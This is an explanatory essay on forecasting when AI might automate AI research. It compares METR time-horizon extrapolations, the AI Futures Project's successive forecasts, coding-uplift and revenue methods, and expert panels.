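The one-month threshold comes from Kwa and colleagues, who applied it to software tasks. METR stands by their long-run extrapolation, which reaches 167 hours in 2030, in its note on limitations. But a model that can do a month of programming can't necessarily do research without people. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) considered 80% success on month-long tasks unlikely by the start of 2028, and doubted that full automation of AI research would follow quickly even if models reached that level by then.

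Cotra gives a reason why a lower threshold might be enough. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she argues that people can rarely divide a one-hour task, such as debugging a failing test, because each step depends on the one before. They can divide a month-long project more easily, and they nearly always divide projects that take years. If AIs could consistently do 80-hour tasks, some could manage a project of any size by assigning pieces of it to the others.

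She doubts this would fully work, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task. But AIs are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do, so she thinks it could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

Kokotajlo used to require an 80% horizon of three years for an automated coder. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At four months per doubling, with no further acceleration, that change alone makes the predicted date about six months earlier. The new requirement may well be right, but the change is based on his impression of one model.

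Researchers can sometimes check a threshold afterwards. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, includes a guess that a horizon of about six months would let AI companies do research and development twice as fast. METR has since estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026, mostly because of AI. The longest reported horizons at that time were about a working week. If METR's estimate is right, the guess was too high by a factor of about 25, or 4.6 doublings. The estimate is uncertain, and Anthropic's unreleased models may have had longer horizons, but a plausible threshold can evidently be wrong by more than a year of progress.

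The date also depends on the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite. Its author had expected a factor of four. It also estimates that horizons are two or three times shorter on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies than on METR's suite, a much smaller gap than Naam's. On these figures, even at the fast doubling time, AI would reach a one-month horizon on easily checked software tasks about 20 months before it did so on ordinary work inside AI companies.

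A forecaster can avoid choosing a threshold by assuming, as Tadepalli does, that each doubling automates a further share of research, but must then estimate that share.

### The infinite-horizon argument

Kokotajlo's finite-skills argument, that longer tasks require fewer and fewer new skills, is one reason to expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially. Another starts from the end point:

1. An AI that can do everything human experts can do would succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite.
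2. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals is still finite at every date.
3. If people build such an AI by some date, its horizon must therefore have grown faster than exponentially before then.

METR's note calls this a good argument. The second step is plain mathematics, but the first is doubtful because experts also fail at long tasks, as METR's contractors often did. An AI could therefore match experts and still have a finite horizon. Even an AI far better than experts might fail half the time at well-specified tasks that would take a person thousands of years.

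The third step also assumes that people will build this AI. Someone who doubts that assumption can accept the first two steps and still conclude that the present trend doesn't lead to such AI.

The argument also gives no date for the acceleration. Horizons could grow exponentially until they reach a century and then rise much faster, or a new training method could produce a sudden jump. A forecast about 2028 depends on whether growth speeds up at horizons of weeks or of centuries.

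Cotra's point about dividing projects suggests when time horizons might start to grow faster. A colleague at METR proposed measuring difficulty by the time a large team would need, instead of the time one person would need. The two times have been similar for METR's tasks so far, which ran up to about 20 hours, but they diverge for longer projects. If team time is the better measure of difficulty, horizons measured in one person's time should start to grow faster than exponentially at about the length models have now reached.

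### How the AI Futures model uses the horizon

The AI Futures Project defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its original model used METR's time horizon to estimate how much "effective compute" an automated coder would require. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the methods, so a company can increase it by buying chips or finding better algorithms.

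The model's doubling difficulty growth factor sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the last. According to METR's note, changing this parameter can move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

A simplified version in calendar time shows why. Let the first doubling take T months and each later one d times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

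T·(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

When d is below 1, the total time never exceeds T/(1 − d), however many doublings there are. With T = 3.6 months and d = 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months. The table gives the number of months needed from a starting horizon of 16 hours.

| Threshold | d = 0.9 | d = 1 (exponential) | d = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| One year | 19 | 25 | 34 |
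| 100 years | 27 | 49 | 96 |

The parameter d hardly matters for a one-month threshold but dominates the forecast for a very distant threshold. Existing data can't determine d well because its early effect is small compared with measurement error. Over the first three doublings, growth with d = 0.9 would be only one month ahead of ordinary exponential growth. Twofold errors in a single model's horizon are common, and each shifts the estimate by one doubling, or 3.6 months.

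### The project's successive forecasts

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 was their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened. It comes after the most likely year when the forecast has a long tail of late dates.

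The project moved its dates back at the end of 2025. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes Kokotajlo as saying that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his prediction was now "around 2030". The medians for an automated coder have moved forward since then:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
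| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The April change came partly from the lower threshold and partly from METR's new task suite and newly tested models. Kokotajlo and Lifland had assumed a doubling time of 5.5 months, which they shortened to 4 and 4.5 months respectively.

These medians are very uncertain. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also gives the dates by which each forecaster sees a 10% and a 90% chance. For Lifland, these are June 2027 and October 2070. The forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown by a government or company would not prove them wrong.

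The latest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, uses a different milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. This is roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather replace all its researchers with it than have the world's best human team without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030.

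They also estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. METR's study of Anthropic influenced them most.

### What a slowdown would do

The horizon trend has several causes, and some could weaken within a few years. Drawing on a decomposition by Whitfill and colleagues, Tadepalli attributes 46% of horizon growth to better software, which leaves 54% for computing power. We can use this split to estimate the effect of a slowdown if we assume that the split applies to the recent trend and that the two contributions are additive.

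If horizons double every 3.6 months, they double 3.3 times a year. Computing power would account for 1.8 of these doublings and software for 1.5.

| Growth in computing power | Doubling time | Time from a 40-hour horizon to one year |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | 3.6 months | 20 months |
| Halves | 4.9 months | 28 months |
| Stops | 7.8 months | 44 months |

The last row is probably too optimistic, because researchers need chips to test new software. If growth in computing power stopped, software would likely improve more slowly too.

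*METR Time Horizons* predicts that money will limit growth in chip purchases. Developers have been buying many more chips each year, but continuing at that rate after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. This is why some people at AI companies used to say that AGI would come either within a few years, while spending was growing rapidly, or much later.

Growth in the compute used for reinforcement learning could slow sooner. A tenfold increase raises the total cost of training by only 9% if reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the compute, but makes training 5.5 times as expensive if it starts at half. The post therefore predicted that horizons would start growing more slowly in 2026 and return to doubling every seven months in 2027. Two years of faster growth would still have left horizons about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been.

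No such slowdown had appeared in METR's 50% horizons by November 2026. A commenter on the post thought the 80% horizons had already returned to their earlier slope after o3, while another wanted more data before calling it a trend. The split between computing power and software can't settle this, because reinforcement learning involves both better methods and more computing power.

### Uplift as an alternative to the horizon

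In August, Lifland and colleagues said that the time horizon had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for their model. Nobody knows how long a horizon an AI would need to count as an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how fast horizons will grow. Lifland and colleagues now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

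An uplift of 1 means no help from AI, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings. That takes 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

The threshold matters less here, since using the full model's required uplift of 32 instead of 20 delays the date by less than four months. The current uplift matters more, since starting from 1.04 instead of 2 would delay the automated coder by almost two years, to spring 2030. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound because METR's second developer trial found a 4% speed-up among new participants.

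Estimates of the growth rate are weak too. In Anthropic's staff surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues accept that staff probably overestimate the benefit, but argue that the growth rate is still informative unless this bias has been increasing. The bias could easily increase, for example if excitement about a new model affects the answers.

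Uplift is thus closer to self-improvement than the time horizon is, but much harder to measure. A forecaster who switches from the horizon to uplift gets a clearer threshold but loses repeatable tests.

### Revenue and the newer methods

Revenue is easier to measure. It has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and the project extrapolates this trend to guess what the leading company would earn when it first has an automated coder. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and how many chips a company uses to serve customers. The project expects Anthropic's revenue growth to slow from tenfold a year to between five- and sevenfold.

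With Kokotajlo's estimates, the horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates. This made him somewhat more confident, since he had chosen the inputs without calculating the results. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one person guessed all the inputs and the three methods share a model of how effective compute grows. The update acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

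The November update combines several other methods. "Research taste" in the table means skill at choosing what to investigate and which experiments to run.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on automated research | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
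| Keep only model runs that match METR's study | February 2027 |

None of these methods extrapolates METR's time horizon directly, although the project had called METR's benchmark the best one for this purpose.

For the last method, the project kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up at least that large. The February date therefore comes from the model's unusual runs, and there is little reason to trust those if the model was wrong. When the project also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

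All of this depends heavily on METR's study. At the low end of its range, AI itself would contribute a factor of only about 1.2, and much of the reason for the new dates would disappear.

### How well forecasters predicted the horizon

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour when Anthropic released it in February 2025. We can project forward from there using the 2025 paper's long-run doubling time of 207 days and compare the result with what happened. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the original report also mentioned a possible recent doubling time of three to five months, based on only six data points, so the table also includes a four-month doubling time.

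| Model | Forecast at 207 days | Forecast at 4 months | METR's later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3.1 hours | 7 hours | 12 hours (5 to 66) |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 6.3 hours | 23 hours | About 40 hours |

Exponential growth continued, but faster than the rate METR emphasised. By September 2026, the long-run forecast was too low by a factor of about six. The faster forecast was too low by less than a factor of two, which is good for a forecast 18 months ahead. The final comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks along the way and only estimated the length of many long ones.

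In January, Cotra guessed that the time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of more than 40. This also turned out too low. Claude Opus 4.6 then solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks that are longer than eight hours at least once each, and she raised her guess to over 100 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 40-hour horizon in early September would reach 100 hours in late January 2027. Her new guess may therefore be slightly too high, but the difference is well within METR's margin of error.

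### How well they predicted the target

Cotra raised her horizon forecast more than fourfold but barely changed her forecast of full automation of AI research. In January she gave full automation a 10% chance by the end of 2026. She began to think this was too high after others questioned it, then returned to about 10% when she revised her horizon forecast. AI still seemed worse than people at research judgement and creativity, so she considered automation much more likely within three to five years than by the end of 2026.

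Kokotajlo has a good general forecasting record. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says an earlier scenario of his resembles a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the four years after he wrote it.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities they had predicted in *AI 2027* were growing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later revised this to 75%, and the August update gives 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and how they are combined. Most of their qualitative predictions for 2025 were on pace. But by August 2026 they had found no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects, which happens in mid-2026 in the scenario.

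In August, uplift in AI software research, the measure closest to self-improvement, was much further behind the scenario than most of the other measures. This was partly because the project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Three months later, the project concluded from METR's study that AI's effect on the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario.

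AI may have become more useful in those three months, but most of this change came from new evidence. It would have been hard to predict from benchmark scores and revenue. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was also surprised, because he had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

Forecasters can therefore be roughly right about time horizons and benchmark scores but badly wrong about what these are used to predict. In this case they seem to have underestimated self-improvement, so their error doesn't support the view that their dates are too early. But their success in forecasting horizons and benchmarks doesn't show that their new dates are right, because none of the dates forecast for a superhuman AI researcher has arrived yet.

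### Panels with much later dates

Many people who take the short forecasts seriously are less confident about 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people treat a possibility as the expected outcome. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people in the AI safety community still expect the most extreme risks in a few years, not a few months.

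Larger panels give far later dates. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of an 80% chance that most panellists will agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

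Different definitions explain part of the difference. The panel's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, while a superhuman AI researcher only has to do AI research. But the AI Futures Project also forecasts a white-collar milestone at least as demanding as the panel's AGI, an AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. The project gives it a 35% to 65% chance before 2028, so the two groups disagree by about two decades on similar questions.

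The panel answered before METR published its study, so some members might now choose earlier dates. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute notes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is evidence against the panel's forecasts of the proxy. The experts could still be right about 2050 if it takes decades to get from high benchmark scores to AI that outperforms professionals in every such occupation.
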